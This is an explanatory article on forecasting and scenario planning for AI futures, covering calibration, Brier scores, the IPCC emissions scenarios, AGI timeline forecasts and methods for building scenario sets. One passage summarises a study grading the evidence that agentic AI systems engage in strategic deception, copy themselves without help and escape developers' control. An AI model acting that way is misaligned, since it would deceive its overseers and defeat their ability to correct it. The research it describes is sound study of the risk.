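# Scenario planning and forecasting for AI futures

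## What forecasts, scenarios and stress tests each claim

A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a defined date, and anyone can score it once the date has passed. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, including causes and consequences. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product of scenario planning as a small set of contrasting, plausible scenarios. Calling a scenario plausible is a weaker claim than assigning it a probability, because it means only that the scenario could happen, given what people know now.

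People who prepare for advanced AI use both forecasts and scenarios, often in the same document. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model, a situation known as deep uncertainty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies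 to put the machines to work.

### Kahn, Wack and Tetlock

Scenario planning began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war and so persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND, supplied the term "scenario", which in film meant the outline of a proposed picture, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024). Kahn used scenarios because planners had almost no real cases to study, and he did not offer them as predictions. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* lists "artificial case histories" among the uses of a scenario, along with forcing analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion.

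In the 1960s Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, and two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, came to ask whether his scenario method would suit business. Millett credits them with changing the meaning of "scenario" from a path leading out of the present, as Kahn used it, to a picture of the world in some later year, however it came about. Wilson's team put probabilities on its four futures and Wack's refused to, and planners still disagree about whether to do so.

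Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, crossed two uncertainties (plentiful or scarce natural gas, and an oil regime that stayed as it was or opened up) to make four scenarios. Wack (1985) admits in *Scenarios* that they were little help to decision makers. He and his colleague Ted Newland then studied what each oil producer and consumer would want. By September 1972 they could show Shell's top managers one family of scenarios in which an oil supply crisis arrived in 1975, and a second in which it did not, meant to show how much would have to go right to avoid one. The real crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Wack says that the scenarios had prepared management for the event, if not for its timing, but that in the months after the presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack ran the work himself, so his account is better evidence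 of how Shell used scenarios than of how much the company gained from them.

The practice of scoring political forecasts owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In 2005 he reported that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues explain that vague wording hides such failures. An expert who says that something "might happen" may mean a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, so no outcome can prove the expert wrong. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions with checkable answers. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013 (AI Impacts, *Evidence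 on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Tetlock's team won, and its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. However, most of the questions were about events less than a year away, and forecasts of AGI often reach much further.

Advocates have tended to treat scenario planning and forecasting as rivals. When VipulNaik (2014) argued in *Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting* that most of the effort on AI should go into scenarios, a commenter replied, "Why wouldn't you do both?" Doing both is sensible, provided that readers can tell which statements are forecasts and which are scenarios.

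### One question, five kinds of statement

The question of whether AI will automate most software engineering by 2030 can't be scored as worded, because it doesn't say what "most" refers to. If it refers to new code, some companies have already passed the mark. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* quotes Snap's chief executive as saying in 2026 that AI generated 65 percent of the company's new code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a much stricter milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone while keeping every engineer it has, because the milestone only describes a preference.

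The question in the examples below is whether, by 31 December 2030, AI systems will do more than half of the work that software engineers did in 2024. Work is measured in the hours people would have needed, and it includes deciding what to build and later maintenance. The examples also assume that forecasters agree in advance to settle the answer with a survey of software companies. The probabilities are invented.

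| Kind of statement | What its author would assert | What it is for | What would show it to be bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 45 percent chance of a yes." | Weighing how much to spend on preparation; learning from the score | No date or test; over many questions, stated probabilities that do not match how often the events happen |
| Exploratory scenario | "Here are four ways the software industry could look in 2030. We rank none of them." | Finding plans that hold up in more than one future | Futures that differ only in degree; one serious future among three straw men |
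| Best-guess scenario | "Automation arrives like this, month by month, and passes the mark in 2028." | Making a vague expectation concrete enough to dispute | Authors who cannot say why they preferred a step to its rival |
| Recommended scenario | "By 2030 AI does most of the work and engineers still check critical systems. Here is how to get there." | Giving people a goal and the first steps towards it | A step that someone would have to take against their own interest, with no reason given |
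| Stress scenario | "In 2029 a fault in one coding agent breaks hospital software, after the suppliers laid off the people who could repair it." | Finding where a plan or institution breaks | A disaster that never touches the plan; a disaster softened until the plan survives |

### What the forecaster's number means

A 45 percent forecast for an event in 2030 is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects the event on present evidence. It can't be a frequency, because there will be only one 2030. A forecaster who means 45 percent should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

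A single outcome can't show whether 45 percent was a good forecast. A long record can, through calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, rain fell only about half the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

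The Brier score penalises both faults. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, the worst possible record scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose that one forecaster gives the software question 45 percent and another gives it 90. If the answer turns out to be yes, the first scores (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 and the second 0.01. If it is no, they score 0.2025 and 0.81. Boldness pays when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong.

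Because the error is squared, forecasters also get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states q should expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 70 percent but states 100 percent raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

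Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable. Brier's original formula, which IARPA's tournament also used, adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2. On that scale, Brier's ten example forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42. Halving these scores makes them comparable with scores from the formula above.

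Few AGI forecasts can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A date extrapolated from a trend may not be a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80 percent success rate, its two trend fits put month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, and year-long tasks between January 2030 and August 2032. The paper rightly calls these dates an extrapolation, not a forecast, because turning them into probabilities requires judging whether the trend will hold and whether benchmark success carries over to software that companies must deploy and maintain. Caution is warranted because, in the paper's own check, a trend fitted only to models from before the coding-agent era was too low for all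 eight later frontier models, whose task lengths were typically 3.6 times what it predicted.

### The likeliest year and the even-odds year

Forecasters often give a date instead of a probability. They commonly choose either the mode, which is the single most likely date, or the median, which is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Here is an invented set of beliefs about when the software milestone will arrive, consistent with the 45 percent above.

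| Year | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 16% | 22% |
| 2029 | 13% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |
| 2032 | 7% | 60% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2028 and the median falls in 2031. A forecaster can therefore consistently say that 2028 is the most likely year, with a 16 percent chance, and that the milestone will probably not have arrived by the end of 2030.

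Beliefs about arrival dates tend to have this lopsided, or right-skewed, shape because the event cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades later than expected. The AI Futures Project adds a reason specific to AI. It projects that growth in computing power and research labour will slow over time, which spreads the later possibilities over more years.

Readers should check which date an author means. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update from the AI Futures Project moved the group's dates slightly earlier. A mid-2028 median implies a better than even chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2030, but the table covers a different event.

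### What the scenario authors assert

Exploratory scenarios come in sets, with no claim that any one is the likeliest. For the software question, a set might include a 2030 in which agents run whole projects and another that follows the argument of AI as Normal Technology. In that account, software work consists of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the executing, but deciding and delivering resist automation however capable the models become. Both scenarios are worth writing because they need different policies. Wack complained of scenarios that merely quantify an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because managers could do nothing with them.

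A good set of scenarios also comes with signposts, observable events that are more likely in some scenarios than in others. Sarma and colleagues propose watching for AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, which should make planners revise any assumption of slow progress. This signpost would not distinguish between the two futures above, since the sandwich argument allows for very capable agents. For that, planners would have to watch who decides what to build and who answers for it afterwards.

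A best-guess scenario is a single detailed path that its authors think is more likely than other paths of equal detail, though it may still be unlikely overall. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful to think with, even when a given one is unlikely.

Two events are enough to see why detail costs probability. Let the first be that by the end of 2029 AI agents reliably finish month-long projects, and give it 60 percent. Let the second be a yes to the software question. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event if some other stated event happens; say that a yes has a 70 percent chance if the agents manage month-long projects and 7.5 percent if they do not. The joint probability, that both events happen, is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. The overall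 chance of a yes adds the other route, 0.4 × 0.075 = 3 percent, and comes to 45 percent. The joint figure is lower than the chance of either event alone, and it can never be higher. Ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, leave a story with an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. It may still be the best guess, if every rival story of ten steps does worse. (Readers often feel that the longer story is the likelier one, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.)

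Wack encountered the same arithmetic at Shell, where staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet 1985 demand. If four provinces all had to succeed and their outcomes were independent, the chance would be under 1 percent.

To recommend a scenario is to claim that people should try to bring it about, so a low probability is not an objection by itself. Millett separates the most likely future from the most desirable one, and suggests asking what would have to happen for the desirable one to become more likely. That question is a good test of a recommended scenario, because an author who can't answer it has only described a future they wish for.

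Planners use a stress scenario, a deliberately severe case, to find out where a plan or institution breaks. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which deserve full plans even if planners think them unlikely. Often the people responsible work through the case in a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion of a simulated incident. What counts as severe depends on the plan. Wack's team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil crisis did not happen for 5 or 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for it. An institution that has based all its plans on automation by 2028 might learn most from a scenario in which little changes until 2040.

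### Coherence, and why it is no measure of likelihood

All four kinds of scenario have to be coherent, so their steps can't contradict each other. If chips are too scarce in 2028 to serve existing customers, AI agents can't also be running in every company that year without some explanation. Every step also needs a cause, so a scenario with a wave of layoffs in 2029 has to include something that changed that year to cause them. Finally, the actors have to behave according to their interests. Shell's planners worked out that Iran's oil reserves would begin to shrink within about five years, and concluded that Iran would then stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Wack writes that they would have done the same in Iran's place. The planners deliberately made one scenario in the second family fail this test by requiring producers to pump as much oil as consumers wanted and leave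 the money in the bank, where inflation would erode its value.

A scenario deserves less belief if it is incoherent and none if it contradicts itself, but coherence alone is no reason to believe it. A scenario in which agents run whole software projects in 2030 and one in which engineers still decide and deliver can both be coherent, yet at most one will happen. An author can also make a story more coherent by adding missing causes, but each added cause is one more thing that has to come true. Kahn added that history often takes turns that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes even in retrospect. He advised authors to aim for plausibility without confining themselves to the most probable behaviour, since a reader who knew no history might not believe any of the events that actually happened.

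## Deciding whether to put probabilities on AI futures

People planning for advanced AI must decide early whether to put probabilities on their scenarios, the question that divided Wilson's team from Wack's, because the decision changes how they write them. Scenarios with probabilities have to cover every possibility without overlapping, or the numbers won't add up to 100 percent. Scenarios without probabilities can overlap and leave gaps, as long as each one teaches the planner something.

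*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes two positions. Scenario planners hold that the future could go in so many ways that people can judge only which futures are plausible. Forecasters hold that people can estimate the odds, turning vague uncertainty into measurable risk. Tetlock and Scoblic want planners to combine the methods (a later section describes how), but several experts who commented on their proposal doubted that this would work under deep uncertainty.

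### The case against numbers

Governments usually score each risk for likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-scoring ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no sound basis for scoring the likelihood of AI risks. Experts' dates for advanced AI differ widely, capabilities can appear abruptly, and AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict. An official who has to enter a likelihood will still enter a guess, and a minister reading the table can't tell it from a figure based on a century of flood records.

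Putting probabilities on scenarios also draws attention to the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues think it unwise to prepare only for that scenario, because even it is unlikely to happen as described. For example, British officials kept influenza at the top of their risk register from 2008 to 2020 and planned for a disease that behaved like it. Their plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

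Scoring risks by likelihood can also exclude severe ones altogether. According to Sam Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords inquiry, British officials compiling the National Security Risk Assessment (published in a public version as the National Risk Register) in 2020 left out anything rarer than a 1-in-100,000-year event. He says they also left out emerging risks more than two years away, having shortened the period from five years in 2019.

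Either rule could keep an AI disaster out of the document. The first would exclude one that AI systems can't cause yet but might by 2031. The second assumes that officials can estimate the likelihood reasonably well. Hilton objects that they can't do this for an unfamiliar risk, so they end up discarding it because of a guess. If an official guesses 1 in 200,000 when the truth is 1 in 200, the document omits a serious risk, and later readers can't question the guess because they never see it.

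The UK government now looks two years ahead for malicious risks such as cyberattacks and five years ahead for all others, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues still describe a two-year limit on all emerging risks. For each risk, officials plan against a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, so severe cases can still drop out at this stage. They class AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure like climate change, and assess it by a separate method. Departments have to show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies, so a sudden AI disaster enters the register mainly as a worse version of another emergency, such as a cyberattack.

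The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) agreed with much of this criticism. It found "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and warned that the scores could give a false sense of confidence.

But the pandemic is weaker evidence against probabilities than critics of the register suggest. In the 2017 register, officials gave new infectious diseases the same likelihood score as pandemic influenza, four out of five. Their mistake was underestimating the impact. They expected up to 100 deaths from a new disease, against 20,000 to 750,000 from influenza, but by November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. Officials had scored only one mild outbreak, and adding a harsher scenario would have helped them more than deleting the likelihoods. Hilton adds that outsiders could do much of their work on the failure only because the register had published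 figures to check.

### The case for numbers

Forecasters reply that planners who leave out probabilities still weight the futures implicitly, because they spend more on preparing for some than for others. In the mid-2000s, US officials used 15 national scenarios to work out what the country would need in an emergency. Twelve involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that the resulting list of needs also leaned toward terrorism. Counting each scenario equally gives terrorism four times the weight of all other disasters combined, but nobody has to defend that ratio because it isn't written down.

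Mengesha and colleagues admit that their own work has the same problem. They assembled 28 AI crisis scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack, and they score a government capability by the share of scenarios in which it would help. Each scenario therefore counts for 1/28 of the score, however likely it is. The set also fits a world of rapid AI "take-off" better than one of slow progress. They defend the set by saying they chose the scenarios to vary along declared lines, such as whether anyone intended the harm, so readers can see where the bias might lie, whereas adding probabilities would bring back the guesswork. That is a fair reason to publish the list, but equal weights are still a guess. According to Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, analysts who switch from judging probabilities to imagining possibilities avoid some errors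 but are still subject to many biases.

Forecasters also complain that nobody can score the word "plausible", any more than "might happen". A planner who hears only "plausible" from ten advisers can't learn over time which of them to trust.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to define "plausible" more strictly. They asked how well 19 existing studies support the fear that developers could lose control of AI systems that seek power. The studies covered eight properties, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself without help. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated a study "speculative" if it had a serious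 failing on any of these criteria. They rated the others weakly or highly plausible, or weakly or highly implausible, depending on the study's quality and the direction of its finding. They rated both strategic deception and loss of control as a whole weakly plausible. They rated self-copying speculative because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions.

Uuk and colleagues stress that these grades describe the evidence and are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely. The scale has the advantage that critics can dispute it study by study, but the result can depend on how strictly raters score. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, would be "highly implausible" under strict scoring and possibly "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. Researchers also can't responsibly test the most dangerous abilities in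 realistic conditions, so the evidence for those may never earn a high grade, even if the danger is real. Planners can use the scale to see which claims need better experiments, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend.

Even a poor probability estimate gives planners a specific claim to examine and dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who put at least a 10 percent chance on catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments carry on as now. On the UK register's scale, 10 percent over five years falls in the same band as the next pandemic. These experts have no scored record on such questions, and their definition of catastrophe is broad, covering either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

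### What a probability can attach to

Part of the disagreement about assigning probabilities to AI futures is over what the number describes. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so forecasting a full storyline is rarely useful. It is much more useful to forecast a class of futures, meaning every future in which a given event happens.

Take the class "AI progress stalls before 2030". To make it scorable, say that a stall has happened if, over any 12 months ending before 2030, the length of the software tasks that AI agents reliably finish grows by less than a quarter. Sarma and colleagues list five things that could bring on a long slowdown: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. A forecaster might give these 6, 3, 4, 1 and 1 percent as the main cause of a stall, which makes 15 percent for the class. (These numbers are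 invented.)

In one storyline within the class, a big lender to data-centre builders fails in March 2028, two AI companies merge, and by autumn new models are barely better than old ones. The chance of this happening is perhaps one in 5,000. Nobody could check that figure, because even a forecaster who had made 5,000 such forecasts should expect only about one to come true. A planner also wouldn't act differently if the chance were one in 50,000. But a government that expected AI companies to pay for its next decade of public spending would act differently if the chance of a stall were 40 percent instead of 15.

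It is a mistake to give four exploratory scenarios 25 percent each, because that implies one of the four must happen, when they are four examples out of a very large number of possible futures. Planners who want numbers should first find the question that separates the scenarios, such as whether progress stalls, and divide the possible answers into classes that don't overlap, including one for "something else". They can then forecast the classes and use each storyline to show what life in one of them might be like.

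### The emissions scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists have already tried publishing scenarios without probabilities, and the consequences unfolded over two decades. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Some described an economic boom powered by fossil fuels and others a quick move to clean technology, but none assumed new climate policy. The team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, called all the scenarios equally sound and declined to say which were more likely. The following year the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

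In *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. He argued that a government deciding how much to spend needs to know whether 5.8°C of warming is a serious prospect or a remote one, and that if experts don't give odds, readers will choose their own, for example by treating every scenario as equally likely. Schneider showed that if readers did this, and did the same with estimates of how strongly the climate responds to emissions, the combined results would cluster in the middle of the range, making the extremes look unlikely even though no one had judged them so.

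Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in the same journal, in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that natural scientists get their probabilities from repeated measurements, which are impossible for the twenty-first century. Because emissions depend on population, technology and political choices, they thought any probability would be a subjective opinion that looked like a measurement. They feared that readers would mistake it for knowledge and stop preparing for surprises.

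Schneider's worry turned out to be the better prediction. In 2011 climate researchers published four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its emissions were near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy. The other three pathways had lower emissions, so researchers comparing climate action with inaction often used RCP8.5 for inaction and called it "business as usual". Climate modellers also liked it because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Many readers came to think that the world was heading towards RCP8.5.

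Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which by some estimates is more coal than could be mined. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, because total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched it to within 1 percent. Both claims can be true, since the pathways had hardly begun to separate by 2020. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. By 2026 the researchers designing scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, led by Detlef van Vuuren, had replaced RCP8.5 with a lower high-emissions scenario. They did so because they judged the old level implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions.

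Attaching a probability to RCP8.5 could have made clear to readers that it was not the expected path, but the probability might easily have been wrong. Emissions grew unusually fast in the 2000s as China industrialised, and an expert asked in 2007 could reasonably have given the highest-emissions scenario a high probability. Still, whoever published that estimate could have revised it as solar power got cheaper, whereas nobody was responsible for revising the label "business as usual".

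Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the outcome depends on choices the readers will make. A conditional forecast accounts for this by stating the choice, for instance by giving the chance of a given level of warming if governments keep their present policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for AI, because officials can learn little from a 20 percent chance of some event about whether anything they do would change it.

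### How well people forecast AI

Planners who want numbers need to know how good the available ones are. Sarma and colleagues' 2026 review for RAND is the fullest account. They describe it as a synthesis of published forecasts, not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The review is more useful for learning who expects what than for judging whose forecasts have been right.

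Almost all forecasts of AGI have moved earlier. Between a 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the automation of all labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, which compares the computing power used for AI with that of the brain, gave a date of around 2050 for AGI, and analysts using newer data in the same kind of model get about 2030.

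A good forecaster should be about as likely to revise up as down, because anyone who expects to revise down soon should do so now. Years of revision in one direction suggest that forecasters were updating too slowly. Sarma and colleagues say that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. It does to some extent, but the people behind the different methods see the same news, such as the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, and read each other's work.

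Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast moved in one year, from 2060 to 2047. The RAND review defines the survey's milestone in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which could arrive much sooner. Some have also long suspected, based on a small dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey's answer, 24 years ahead, falls within that range.

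No one can score these dates yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI score in mid-2022 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding scores in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. After months of structured argument, the two groups still disagreed widely about the long-term risks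 of AI. Sarma and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to questions about unprecedented events.

There is also an early result in mathematics. In a 2025 survey by the same institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. These problems are a handful of famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. The Brier scores are 0.04 for the first group and 0.49 for the second.

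All these misses were in the same direction, but they were also on the same kind of question. Test scores and competition results are easy to define, and AI has improved especially fast at mathematics. The misses give planners good reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI abilities over the next few years, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly employers will put those abilities to use. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, though they warn that software can spread much faster.

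Informed people still disagreed by decades in 2026, as these forecasts show. Some of the dates are predictions and others medians.

| Who | What has to happen | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, January 2026 | AI models perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | 2027 or 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | The Automated Coder milestone from the previous section | Mid-2028 |
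| Metaculus forecasters, early 2026 | AI meets the website's own test for AGI, which is easier than many | About 2033 |
| "Economic skeptics", as Sarma and colleagues call them | AI transforms the economy | 2040s or later |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines automate all labour | 2116 |

Some of these people may agree. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Others disagree, mainly about whether present methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data, and about how fast companies and regulators will adapt.

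### Choosing a forecast, a scenario set or both

A planner can settle the choice for one decision at a time.

1. Write down the decision, the options, and the date by which someone has to choose. Then try numbers from across the whole range that informed people defend. If the choice never changes, skip the forecast and use scenarios to work out the details. Naming the agency that would lead in an AI crisis is probably a decision like this, since it costs little and would help in many kinds of crisis. When Mengesha and colleagues compared capabilities under five decision rules, getting institutions mobilised came at or near the top under most of them, although they had rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities.

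2. If the choice does change, find roughly where it changes. (A later section gives the calculation.) A forecast has to be only precise enough to show which side of that point the planner is on. In war games in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, so with AI the number often matters.

3. Turn the uncertainty into a class of futures with a test and a deadline. If nobody can write a test that both optimists and pessimists would accept, a probability will only hide the disagreement, and scenarios are the better tool.

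4. Look at the horizon and at how similar forecasts have done, using the table below. The cut-offs are rules of thumb. Forecasters have their best record on questions that resolve within a year, while the tournament forecasts from 2022 were already badly wrong about AI mathematics after three.

5. Keep a separate list of severe cases, and don't let a low number remove anything from it. A probability can help to decide how much to spend on a case, but officials have to look at the case first.

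| Horizon and record | What to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a year, with many scored forecasts of the same kind | Forecast | Whether to sign a two-year contract for a coding tool that a rival may soon overtake |
| One to five years, with a short or lopsided record | Both: a range of forecasts, and scenarios for what each answer would mean | How many software engineers to train for 2031 |
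| More than five years, or no record | Scenario set, with forecasts only for early steps that will resolve soon | What schools should teach children who will start work in the 2040s |

Suppose that an education ministry has to decide in 2027 how many places to fund on software courses that end in 2031. It would fund fewer if it thought AI was 70 percent likely to be doing most of today's software work by the end of 2030, and more if it thought 20 percent, so the probability matters. The software question from the previous section already has a test and a deadline. But the forecast has to look about four years ahead, past forecasts have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and forecasts of adoption have almost no track record. The ministry should therefore ask several forecasters and keep their answers separate, because an average would hide how much they disagree. It should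 also write at least two scenarios, one in which few graduates find work and one in which engineers still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. If the forecasts fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes, it would be sensible to fund the places one year at a time and ask the forecasters again in 2028.

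## Building a set of coherent AI scenarios

Planners can build a scenario set in eight steps. They state the decision, list the drivers that could affect it, set aside whatever is already settled, choose the few uncertainties that matter most, combine them, remove contradictions, write the stories, and ask outsiders to challenge the result. Two organisations have explained how they did this for AI in enough detail for others to check: the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government.

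### From a decision to a short list

Suppose a mid-sized country must choose in 2027 how to get AI for its public services. It can rent systems from American companies, or it can build data centres and run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Planners can decide which uncertainties to keep in their scenarios by asking which ones could change this choice. Faster progress at the leading companies could leave open-weight models far behind, and a race between the US and China could lead the US to restrict access to the best systems. Planners can leave out whether the public comes to believe that AI is conscious, which could matter enormously to society without changing this choice.

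In August 2024 the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate drivers, which it calls parameters. It kept only those that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions in AI. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials gathered 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five. They also listed changes that experts thought fairly certain, such as continued improvement in the most capable models over the next few years, and assumed these in every scenario.

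A driver counts as settled only if it holds in every scenario. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the earlier set, the Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. But in one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at that level, so concentration is an uncertainty. Uncertainties can also be resolved during a project. The Centre for Future Generations included the November 2024 US presidential election among its 25 parameters, and voters decided it before the project was half finished.

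The centre cut its list from 25 parameters to nine by looking at where each one sits in a chain of causes. It dropped public backlash as too far upstream, because a backlash would work mainly through other parameters, such as the chance of a treaty. It also dropped job loss as too far downstream, because it expected this to follow from how much AI can do on its own.

Four of the nine that remained concern the technology:

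- AI agents reliably do routine office tasks.
- AI speeds up AI research at least threefold.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a "scalable alignment" method, one that keeps an AI system's goals in line with theirs even when people can no longer judge its work.

The other five concern who has the technology and what governments do:

- The US leads China by less than a year.
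- One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models are available.
- The US and Chinese governments are racing, each with a project worth over $10 billion.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of the most advanced models.

Each has a test that could be settled by looking, which makes the next step much easier.

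### Two ways to combine uncertainties

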